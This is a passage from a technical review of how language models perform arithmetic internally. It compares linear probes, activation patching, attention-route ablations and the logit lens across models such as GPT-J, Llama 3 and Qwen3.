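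These figures come from data sets in which about half the answers were wrong. With Gemma's usual error rate of 1% on plain sums, a detector with 95% accuracy would mostly raise false alarms. Out of 10,000 sums, it would flag about 99 of the 104 wrong answers, but also about 495 correct ones.

They also used a detector to prompt corrections. It flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those flagged were wrong. After each flagged step, they inserted a remark such as "That step looks suspicious", repeated the equation up to the equals sign and let the model finish it again. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and kept all 22 correct ones. A blunter remark that called the step "definitely wrong" led to 16 corrections and made one correct step wrong. The corrections are not evidence that the model uses the digit the probe decodes, because the detector only determines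 which steps the model is asked to redo.

When a probe gives the right answer and the model writes a wrong one, Sun and colleagues think the probe is probably refining partial, noisy information about the result. Wen and colleagues trace most wrong digits to the carry, which suggests how this could work. A probe trained on correct digits could start from the digit the model is about to write and learn to recognise states in which the carry is doubtful. It would then give the right digit even though the model never computed it.

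The layer the probe reads also matters. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the last layer found the correct value, out of about fifty possible values, in 73.9% of cases where the model had written a wrong one. The paper uses this result to support the idea that the information was present but not used. But only the unembedding reads the last layer, so if it produces the wrong token, any information about the right one has gone unused at that point, whether or not earlier layers used it.

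Sometimes the right result seems to be missing. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had to recall two numbers and add them. The sum appeared among the top-ranked number tokens 10 to 16 times more often when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. The two numbers being added were easier to find in the failures than in the correct answers (55% against 34% for DeepSeek V3). This suggests the models had recalled the numbers in the failures but not added them. However, the method only detects the sum when it is a highly ranked token, so a probe might still have found it in another form.

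### A check that runs before the result is ready

A model can also compute the right result too late for another part of the computation to use it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They showed each model a short solution such as "5 + 8 = 16. So, Jane has 13 apples" and asked whether it was valid. The model passed only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a correct one.

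They then looked for the connections between attention heads and MLPs that the models use for this check. Patching every connection separately would take too many runs, so they estimated the effect of each one as

$$(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

Here $z$ is the activation that the connection carries. It has one value from the run on the faulty solution (called "clean" because the model detects an error in that run) and one from the run on the correct solution. The margin $m$ is the difference between the logits for the two verdicts, and the gradient $\partial m/\partial z$ measures how strongly a small change in $z$ affects it. A set of 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, was enough to reproduce the model's margin almost exactly. Such a set is called a circuit.

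The circuits for checking lay mostly in the middle layers, at the position where the last sentence gives the number of apples. They included what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. These attention heads attend strongly from that number to the result in the equation when the digits of the two match, but they do not check either number against 5 + 8. Solutions with the same mistake in both places, such as "5 + 8 = 16. So, Jane has 16 apples", should therefore go undetected, and they usually did.

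| Model | Wrong result in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models were right every time when they had to complete the equation themselves. But the circuits for computing the result were mainly in higher layers, and linear probes could read the correct result reliably only there. Phi-3, which was best at catching the repeated mistake, was also the model whose result was easiest to read in the middle layers.

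The probes are weak evidence on their own. Only 45 ordered pairs of single digits have a two-digit sum, and each probe had 4,000 training examples, so the same sums almost certainly appeared in both training and testing. Memorisation could explain the high accuracy in late layers, but not the low accuracy in earlier ones. The low accuracy could partly be due to short training, since each probe was trained on the data only once.

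Connecting the two processes provides better evidence. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the layer-22 hidden state at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the layer-1 state at the second digit. In "5 + 8 = 16", the model predicts the next digit from the state at the 1, so in late layers that state should favour a 3. Adding it to the state at the 6 probably lets the middle layers compare the expected digit with the written one.

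Accuracy on repeated mistakes rose by around 81%. This presumably means percentage points, since accuracy started at 12% and the paper describes the gap as effectively closed. A general bias towards answering "invalid" could not explain the rise, because the model also had to accept the correct solutions. Accuracy on mistakes in the equation alone hardly fell. Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3 also improved considerably, and Llama improved less. The checking process could use the result once it was available early enough.

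In another test, they took the attention patterns of six consistency heads from a run in which Qwen-2.5-1.5B had detected an error, multiplied them by 3.1, and used them in a run with a repeated mistake. This also made the model better at detecting repeated mistakes, but the scaling made the intervention stronger than anything these heads do normally.

### Removing or replacing what the probe finds

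To find out whether a decodable quantity is only a by-product, researchers change the part of the hidden state that encodes it. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that a probe has identified. The part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along them is $UU^\top h$, and there are two common ways to change it:

$$h' = h - UU^\top h \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + UU^\top (h_{\text{other}} - h)$$

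Ablation removes the part of the activation that the probe reads, and activation patching replaces it with the corresponding part from a run on another input. If the probe reads a carry and the model uses it, replacing a 0 with a 1 should raise the answer digit that receives the carry by one.

A probe can rely on different directions from the ones the model uses. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $c + n$ and $n$, where $c$ is the carry and $n$ is an unrelated number. A linear probe can recover the carry by subtracting the second entry from the first, which gives the two entries weights of equal size and opposite sign. But the second entry alone contains no information about the carry, and a later layer may use it for something else.

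*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows such a mismatch in Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. The directions that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model's output overlapped by about 12%. Removing directions that mattered to both flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for those that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

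Dalton tried to control the carries that his probes had decoded in Olmo-3-7B. Pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. He then used a method that learns which part of a state to swap between two sums with opposite carries. He counted a swap as successful only if the digit in the chosen column changed as predicted and the rest of the answer stayed the same. Swaps succeeded on one of 64 test pairs for the model after its first stage of post-training, and on eight of 64 for the finished model.

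Replacing the entire layer-27 hidden states of the eight tokens before the column's calculation never worked. These states contain everything a linear probe could have read there, so a badly chosen direction cannot fully explain the failure. But the model could still draw on the operands and any written carries at other positions, or it might already have used the carry in an earlier layer. Dalton accepts that a different intervention might succeed.

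An intervention can also fail because the researcher looks at the wrong output. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied addition and subtraction with results up to 99 in Gemma 4 12B, which writes one digit at a time. In layer 43 of 48, just before the answer, they found 22 directions that largely control the answer. Swapping the state's components along these directions between two runs swapped the answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

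Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions into nine that affect the digit logits directly and thirteen that do not. The thirteen still encoded the number. Using only those, they could identify a value among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, after using other values to align the states from different kinds of input. Accuracy was 5.2% with shuffled labels, which is about chance, but 38.3% with thirteen random directions that also avoided the digit logits. Accuracy well above chance is therefore not enough to single out particular directions.

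The thirteen directions appear to influence the second digit of the answer, although swapping them alone produced the other run's answer in at most 6.4% of cases. To test their effect on the second digit, Juan and colleagues combined the nine directions from a run whose answer was, say, 52 with the thirteen from a run whose answer was 57, and put them into a third run. Both answers start with 5, so the model should write a 5 in either case. The model then completed the answer from the run that supplied the thirteen directions, 57 in this example, in 69% of cases, compared with 9% when those directions came from an unrelated number. When the researchers supplied the first digit themselves, the model's top choice for the second digit matched the run that supplied the thirteen directions in 77.6% of cases.

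### A controlled test with brackets

With arithmetic, researchers don't know which of several possible procedures a model has learned. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used a simpler task. They trained tiny two-layer models, with one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to know the type of the last one still open. It does not need to know the depth, which is the number of open brackets. In this example, the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

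In four models trained on harder versions of the task, a linear probe nevertheless accounted for 71% to 89% of the variance in depth. Removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy on brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered this accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

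Sharma and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure, but on weaker evidence. The probe's predictions correlated only weakly (0.35) with the true distance and were less accurate than always guessing the average. Removing two of the probe's directions did not affect the model's accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points.

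The removals may also understate what the model uses. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the last layer, so removing something there can't affect the earlier attention step that finds the matching bracket. When they removed the corresponding directions from the query and key vectors instead, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. So the information that seemed unused in the last layer may have helped attention find the right bracket.

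They also trained a probe to read the type of the last open bracket from the last layer, and it was always right. Removing the direction the probe found did much less damage than blocking the attention connection. Yet the model must use this information, because the unembedding can't produce the right closing bracket without it. The state probably also encodes the type in other directions, so removing a probe's direction may not remove the information, even when the model uses it.

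## How does information travel from the operands to the answer?

Llama 3 8B receives the prompt "47 + 38 =" as a start-of-text marker followed by four tokens. It predicts the answer, 85, from the hidden state at the equals sign, which at first contains no information about either number. In a single forward pass, the model must move information about 47, 38 and the plus sign to that position and compute the sum.

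### The first map of the route

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan traced how information travels from the operands to the answer in four models. They studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) in most detail and repeated the main tests on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each prompt was a question such as "How much is 47 plus 38?", preceded by two solved examples.

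They used activation patching on pairs of questions with the same wording but different numbers. They copied the output of a single attention block or MLP, rather than a whole hidden state, from the first question's run into the second's. That output contains only what the component contributes, so the method shows where new information enters the residual stream.

If $r$ is the answer to the first question and $r'$ the answer to the second, the effect of a replacement is

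$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_{\text{after}}(r)}{P_{\text{before}}(r)} + \frac{P_{\text{before}}(r')}{P_{\text{after}}(r')}\right) - 1$$

where the subscripts mark the probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose the first question is 47 + 38 and the second is 26 + 13. If the replacement raises the probability of 85 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 39 from 0.60 to 0.40, the two ratios are 3 and 1.5. Their average is 2.25, so the effect is 1.25. Because the formula uses relative changes, the small rise counts for more than the much larger fall. A version based on log probabilities led to the same conclusions.

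In GPT-J, large effects appeared in the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and in the MLPs around layer 20, also at the last position. Replacing operators instead of numbers gave a similar pattern. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that early layers process each number at its own position, attention carries the information to the last position, and late MLPs produce the result.

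To separate operands from results, the researchers chose pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If an MLP output encodes the result, replacing it with the output from the other question should change little. The researchers measured how much of the total MLP effect, on a logarithmic scale, came from the last position in the upper half of the layers.

| Pairs of questions | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat |
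|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Same answer | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The attention effects kept roughly the same shape in both settings, peaking at layer 13. This supports the proposed division of labour. However, an MLP output that fully encoded both operands would also leave the answer unchanged, so the test alone can't rule out that some late MLPs still pass operands along.

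Stolfo and colleagues also checked whether the late MLPs handle any numerical answer. They gave GPT-J questions that require looking up a number, like "Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late MLPs' share was only 8.7%. It was 4.2% for factual questions, such as which country has Paris as its capital. For those questions, the largest effects were in early layers at the subject's name.

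One experiment compared the 400 most important neurons for different tasks, out of the 4,096 in the output of GPT-J's layer-19 MLP. Sums in numerals and sums in number words shared half of these neurons. Arithmetic and number lookup shared 22% or 23%, and arithmetic and factual questions shared about 10%, the overlap expected by chance.

### Decoding after every block

Replacing an output shows that it matters, but not what it contains. To examine the contents, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the logit lens to two older models at the last position, after attention and after the MLP in each layer. GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, solved 97% of additions with numbers up to 99 and 79% of larger ones with results up to 520. GPT-2 XL solved 8% of the smaller additions and none of the larger ones.

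In GPT-NeoX, number tokens had 87% to 99% of the probability after attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21. The first operand was the top prediction after some attention block in 49% of the larger additions, and the second operand was in 45%. Neither operand appeared among the top predictions after an MLP. The correct result began to rise in the rankings around layers 35 to 40 for larger sums, and as early as layer 26 for small ones.

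In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands ever reached the top rank. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function, where attention brings in one operand explicitly as an argument and the model gradually transforms the other, which it holds in a less visible form. The evidence for this is thin because the logit lens only detects information in output form. The second operand may arrive in the same way as the first without reaching the top rank.

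Swapping activations between prompts shows that information can appear in the logit lens well after the model starts using it. The experiment used pairs of prompts that differed in one element, such as 78 + 62 and 78 + 93, or 78 + 62 and 78 − 62, and exchanged the output of one attention block at the last position between them. The model was sensitive to these swaps in layers 12 to 19. Exchanging the operator information in layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct result by more than 30%. The plus sign first appeared reliably in the lens more than twenty layers later, after attention in layer 37, where it ranked first with a probability of 0.99.

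GPT-2 XL also brought operands to the last position, but its predictions after attention and after the MLPs looked much alike. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the division of labour between attention and MLPs seems crucial for arithmetic. But they compared only two models, which also differ in size and training data, so the lack of this division in GPT-2 XL could just as well be a symptom of poor arithmetic as its cause. Stolfo and colleagues have somewhat better evidence, because they compared the same model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B on sums with three numbers brought its accuracy to about 40% and raised the late MLPs' share of the effect from 13.5% to 24.7%.

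### How few layers of transfer are enough?

The experiments so far change one block at a time and leave every other route open. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) closes almost all the routes and looks for the smallest set that still produces the right answer. It mainly studies Llama 3 8B, whose 32 layers it numbers from 0 to 31.

Their first tool, context-aware mean ablation, makes each position wait. It replaces the hidden state at position $i$ after a number of layers with an average:

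$$\tilde{h}_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_i^{(l)} \mid x_i\big]$$

The average runs over prompts of the same form that have the same token $x_i$ at that position but random numbers elsewhere. In "47 + 38 =", the state at 38 becomes the average over "12 + 38 =", "91 + 38 =" and so on. It still encodes that 38 is the second number in an addition, but nothing about the 47. The state at 47 doesn't change, because no earlier token varies. The state at the equals sign no longer encodes either number.

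Their other tool, attention-based peeking, masks attention so that a position can draw only on chosen earlier positions. They always left the opening marker visible because many attention heads put most of their weight there when there is no information to retrieve, and hiding it severely degrades the model's performance.

The restricted model was tested on prompts that the full model answers correctly. For sums of three numbers, all positions could wait through layers 0 to 14 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapsed if they also waited through layer 15. After the wait, only the last position needed to attend to other tokens, and only in layers 15 and 16. It needed no further input from the numbers in the remaining 15 layers. This version of the model still answered 99.5% of the prompts correctly.

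In "47 + 38 + 12 =", a model could add 47 and 38 at the position of the 38, then pass 85 on to later positions. The waiting period removes any such partial sum, and the model still answers correctly, so the partial sum isn't necessary. The unrestricted model could also be computing partial sums along the way.

To check that the two layers matter in the unrestricted model, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 caused one on all but two tasks. In the restricted model, they removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in these layers and kept 95.5% accuracy on three-number sums. Three of the five remaining heads each attended to a different operand.

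Two layers of transfer are not always enough. The restricted Llama 3 8B kept 85.4% of its correct answers on two-number additions written like "47 + 38 =", fewer than with three numbers, and 71.0% on multiplication. It kept all of them when the addition was worded as "The sum of 47 and 38 is". After waiting nine layers, Pythia 6.9B needed seven layers of transfer and GPT-J needed eight, and they still kept only 62% and 65% of their correct additions.

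The restricted model failed almost completely when the same sum was written as a story about cookies or as a short Python program, retaining 0.5% and 0.1% of correct additions, respectively. In such prompts the numbers are tied to names or variables, and attention probably has to link them before the final transfer. These experiments restrict attention within a single forward pass. Masking between written steps uses the same operation for a different purpose.

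### Where the two numbers become one

Once 47 and 38 have reached the equals sign, the model still has to add them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, narrowed this step down to the layer 18 MLP in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a search for small sets of directions at the last position that change the answer as predicted when swapped between two prompts. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, swapping an operand just before this MLP worked in over 95% of cases. Just after it, swapping an operand worked far less often, while swapping the result now worked in nearly every case. The same pattern appeared on plain addition.

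The questions about months help check what this MLP computes. Feucht and colleagues found that to find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve months. When they copied the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the August question into an addition prompt, it tended to write 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the addition had worked and the error came from converting the sum to a month.

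### Many narrow rules or one procedure?

Researchers agree more on this route than on what the late MLPs do with the operands. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that these MLPs apply a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. Each rule corresponds to an MLP neuron that becomes active for a certain pattern of numbers and raises the logits of matching answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for instance, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. It helps with 226 − 68 = 158, but it raises the logit of 158 no more than those of many other numbers.

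Several imprecise rules can together pick out the exact answer. Suppose one neuron responds to sums between 80 and 89 and another to sums ending in 5. For 47 + 38, the first raises the scores of all ten numbers from 80 to 89, and the second raises the scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on. 85 is the only answer whose score both neurons raise.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to come close to the full model's score. The score, 0.96 for the whole circuit, is based on the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even when it ranks a wrong number first. They then defined types of rule from activation patterns and automatically matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to these types. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29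 percentage points on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on prompts that did not.

They also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong ones had more matching rules on average, but the neurons together pushed slightly less towards the right answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same stage as a single procedure they call the Clock algorithm. It uses the helix from earlier sections, which gives each number one angle for each of several periods. For each period, the algorithm adds the angles of the two operands. For 47 + 38, the angles with a period of 10 are 252° and 288°. They sum to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for a last digit of 5. With a period of 100, the angles are 169.2° and 136.8°, and their sum of 306° corresponds to 85.

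"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. This separates late MLPs that still read the operands from those that already read the result, which the 2023 experiments did not do. To test this account, the researchers replaced the activity of the most important neurons with values from a fitted formula made of periodic waves, and switched off the rest. The model performed about 75% as well as with the neurons' real activity.

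Adding two angles requires multiplying their sines and cosines, as in

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark show which helices go into the MLPs and which come out, but they could not find the calculation in between, so it remains a hypothesis. The helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they studied.

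The two accounts overlap. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 is active for sums with certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it under a rule about remainders. The model could therefore be using a procedure based on waves even though 91% of the neurons can be sorted into such types. Errors don't distinguish the accounts either, because a noisy version of a general procedure also makes mistakes. Rules about ranges are a better test. A neuron that follows a wave with period 100 and peaks for results from 150 to 180 should peak again from 250 to 280, whereas a true range detector should not.

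Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that the model uses some common structure for different kinds of addition. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that take part in adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons form separate groups, each computing the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. If the model had separate rules for weekdays, months and hours, we would expect periods of 7, 12 and 24, but no group has any of these. Probes trained only on plain sums could also steer answers about months, but Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their natural size, which suggests that the model also uses something other than the waves.

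All of this evidence comes from models that read multi-digit numbers as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues point out that written addition depends on separating the digits, so models that read one digit at a time may work differently. Wen and colleagues found that most of Qwen3-4B's errors come from the carry, which suggests that such models do work differently.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

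A general adding mechanism should work however the sum is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* on Llama 3 8B and Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and kept only problems that the model solved. They ranked the MLP neurons separately for each format by replacing their activity at the last position.

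The lists of top-ranked neurons for the three formats overlapped most when they contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Further down the rankings, neurons were more specific to one format. Naganna and colleagues kept the shared neurons and set all others from layer 16 upwards to their average activity. With roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer left unchanged, the score for addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model. Setting only the shared neurons to their average activity quickly lowered the score, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

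This is compatible with the failure of the two-layer route on word problems and code. Naganna and colleagues left attention and the first 16 layers untouched, so the numbers could still reach the last position in a different way for each format. The processing that the formats share begins after that. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could first read the answer more than half the time at layer 19 in all three formats.

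They also looked at problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. When the failed run used symbols, copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons repaired almost none.

The repairs don't establish Naganna and colleagues' conclusion that failures in one format come from the wrong activity in a common circuit rather than from a different circuit. Many of the transplanted neurons respond to the result and write it into the residual stream, and they came from a run with the same operands that had already reached the right answer. Transplanting them therefore partly inserts the answer, which could succeed even if the failed run had used other neurons up to that point. Transplanting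 only neurons that respond to the operands would be a stricter test.

It is also less clear that the shared neurons follow the same rules in each format. Naganna and colleagues assigned each neuron one or more of Nikankin and colleagues' rule types, separately for symbols, words and code. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of types in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the types in two formats, where 1 means identical sets, so many neurons keep part of their role when the format changes.

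Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, which examines the connections between attention heads and MLPs in five models. The connections that mattered for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" were similar whether the expression was in numerals or in words. Different connections mattered when the models had to spell out the same expression in words without calculating it.

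## What does the logit lens show, and what does it miss?

Baeumel and colleagues found that in GPT-NeoX-20B, the plus sign affects the answer more than twenty layers before it appears reliably in the logit lens. The delay comes from what the lens computes.

### The formula and its origin

The logit lens takes the hidden state $h^{(l)}$ from layer $l$ and treats it as if it came from the last layer:

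$$\mathrm{lens}\big(h^{(l)}\big) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding.

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual prediction. At earlier layers it leaves something out. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final state is

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(l)} + F_{l+1} + F_{l+2} + \cdots + F_L$$

where $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the lens sets all these later outputs to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

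The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. The post applied the final step of a 48-layer version of GPT-2 to the model's intermediate states. In the earliest layers, the top tokens often made no sense or were shallow guesses, such as a word of the right grammatical type. The guesses then improved, and the probabilities often came close to the final ones long before the last layer. After "model with 175", for example, the top token was "million" in some layers and a comma in later ones, while the original text continued with "billion".

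The lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist notes, a model could rotate its vectors in every layer and still produce the same output, but the lens would return nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons GPT-2 mostly avoids this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so information stays in the same directions unless training moves it. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies, and some models follow them less closely than GPT-2.

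Researchers also apply the formula differently, so two papers can report different top tokens for the same hidden state. In most recent models, the normalisation divides the vector by the typical size of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division scales all the logits by the same factor, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The learned weights can change both. The plots in *interpreting GPT* include the normalisation without the learned weights, and *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) leaves out the whole step.

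### Rank, probability and margin

A list of logits has tens of thousands of entries or more, so researchers reduce it to a single readout. They may report the top token, the rank of the correct token, its probability, or its logit margin, which is its logit minus that of a competing token. These readouts can move in opposite directions. In an example with invented logits, a model with a four-token vocabulary is about to write the first digit of 651, the answer to 123 + 392 + 136.

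| | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "6" | 2 | 4 |
| Logit of "5" | 1 | 3.5 |
| Logit of "7" | 0 | 1 |
| Logit of "the" | 3 | 0 |
| Top token | the | 6 |
| Rank of "6" | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of "6" | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Margin of "6" over "5" | 1 | 0.5 |

By layer 25, the correct digit, 6, has become the top prediction and its probability has more than doubled, because the word "the" is no longer a strong competitor. But the margin of 6 over 5, the answer without the carry, has halved. A researcher interested in the carry would learn more from the margin than from the probability.

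The margin depends only on the two tokens it compares:

$$z_6 - z_5 = \ln\frac{P(6)}{P(5)} = (u_6 - u_5)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

Here $z$ is a logit and $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding. Apart from the normalisation, this is a sum over everything the layers have added to $h$, so a researcher can work out how much each layer contributed. The result depends on the choice of competitor. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the logit of the correct token minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong ones.

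### Sums that a probe finds first

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, compared the lens with linear probes in the 32-layer LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 347 + 156 = ", and Yan read the hidden state at the final space. Probes for the sum were close to chance in layers 0 to 8, improved sharply around layer 16 and were almost always right from layer 19. Probes for the carries were also close to 100% accurate by layer 19.

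The answer appeared much later with the logit lens. Yan tested it on 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers with three-digit results, which are single tokens in this model. For every sum, the correct token first reached the top rank between layers 23 and 31. Yan gives layer 30 as the most common in one passage, with 45.4% of the sums, but layer 28 in another.

The layer at which probes can first decode the sum is consistent with findings in closely related Llama models, where the operands arrive mainly in layers 15 and 16 and the MLP in layer 18 combines them. So the sum seems to be decodable about ten layers before it takes the form of an output token.

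Part of this gap may come from the tests. Each sum probe chose among ten results with the same hundreds and tens digits, such as 500 to 509, so it only needed the last digit. The lens had to rank the correct result, such as 503, above every other token in the vocabulary. Yan also trained probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits of sums from a wider range, and these became reliably accurate only after about layer 28, close to where the lens found the answer. Some of that delay could be due to having less training data, since these probes had 1,000 problems in total and the sum probes had 400 for each possible sum. Yan's lens formula also omits the normalisation, whose learned weights could have changed the layer at which a token first ranked top.

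Wen and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the probes and the lens to identify the same digit from the same states. They tested Qwen3-4B on sums of three or four numbers.

| Layers | Linear probes | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | Near chance | Near chance |
| 24–29 | Above 90% | Low |
| 30–36 | High | Rises sharply to match the probes |

(A figure caption in the same paper gives the probes' accuracy as over 80% from layer 24.) The pattern was the same for the correct digit and the digit the model wrote. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model computes the digit in a form not aligned with the vocabulary, then converts it to an aligned form from layer 30 onwards.

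The conversion is plausible, but the probes may have done some of the arithmetic in layers 24 to 29. Suppose the state holds the last digit of the column sum, $r$, and the incoming carry, $c$, as two separate values. A linear classifier can then give each digit $s$ the score

$$2s(r + c) - s^2$$

which is highest when $s = r + c$. With $r = 5$ and $c = 1$, the digits 5, 6 and 7 score 35, 36 and 35. The rule fails only when the total passes 9, which happens in about 10% of columns when three long random numbers are added. A probe could therefore reach 90% accuracy before the model has combined the two values. Testing the probes only on columns where the total passes 9 would show whether the result digit is already there.

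### A perfect probe and a useless lens

The logit lens can give the same output whichever answer is correct, even when a probe can always recover the answer from the hidden state. This would happen in a model with two possible answers, "4" and "7", whose hidden states have two entries. Suppose the unembedding row is (1, 0) for "4" and (−1, 0) for "7", and the hidden state is (0.1, 2) when the answer is 4 and (0.1, −2) when it is 7. The lens uses only the first entry, so it picks "4" both times, while a probe can read the correct answer from the sign of the second entry.

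For the state (0.1, 2), the logit of "4" is 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 2 = 0.1 and the logit of "7" is −0.1. The state (0.1, −2) gives the same logits, because both rows have a zero in the second place. The lens ranks "4" first both times, so it is right half the time if the two answers are equally common. Normalising the state shrinks the margin but doesn't change the order. A probe that checks whether the second entry is positive is always right.

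Now suppose the next layer adds the second entry to the first. The states become (2.1, 2) and (−1.9, −2), and the lens is right in both cases. The layer only copied the answer into a direction that the unembedding uses, but to someone using only the lens, it would seem to have computed the answer. The layer at which a token appears in the lens therefore may not be the layer that computed it.

Real models have far more room for information that the logit lens misses. The ranking of the ten digit tokens depends only on the differences between their unembedding rows, which span at most nine directions. A hidden state in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 entries, so at least 2,551 directions don't directly affect the ranking. The lens can't detect a digit stored as an angle on a circle, for example, if the circle lies in those directions. In Gemma 4 12B, Juan and colleagues found thirteen directions that encoded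 a number without directly affecting the digit logits.

*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) reports an equally sharp contrast outside arithmetic, in models that process several kinds of input besides text. In three of these models, the lens showed almost no signal in any layer, while trained linear probes decoded it with 83% to 99% accuracy. So if the lens doesn't show a result, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

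### Numbers split into pieces or spelled out

The lens can also rank only tokens in the model's vocabulary. Llama 3 has no token for 1455, the product of 15 and 97, and splits it into 145 and 5. At the position just before the answer, the lens can therefore show 145 at best. But 145 is also a number itself and the first token of every number from 1450 to 1459. With Qwen's single-digit tokens, the lens could show only the first digit, 1.

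The digits after the first become visible one by one at later positions, but only when the model writes the number out. A researcher looking for an unwritten intermediate result of 85 in Qwen can check for an 8, but can't tell whether the number is 85, 80 or just 8.

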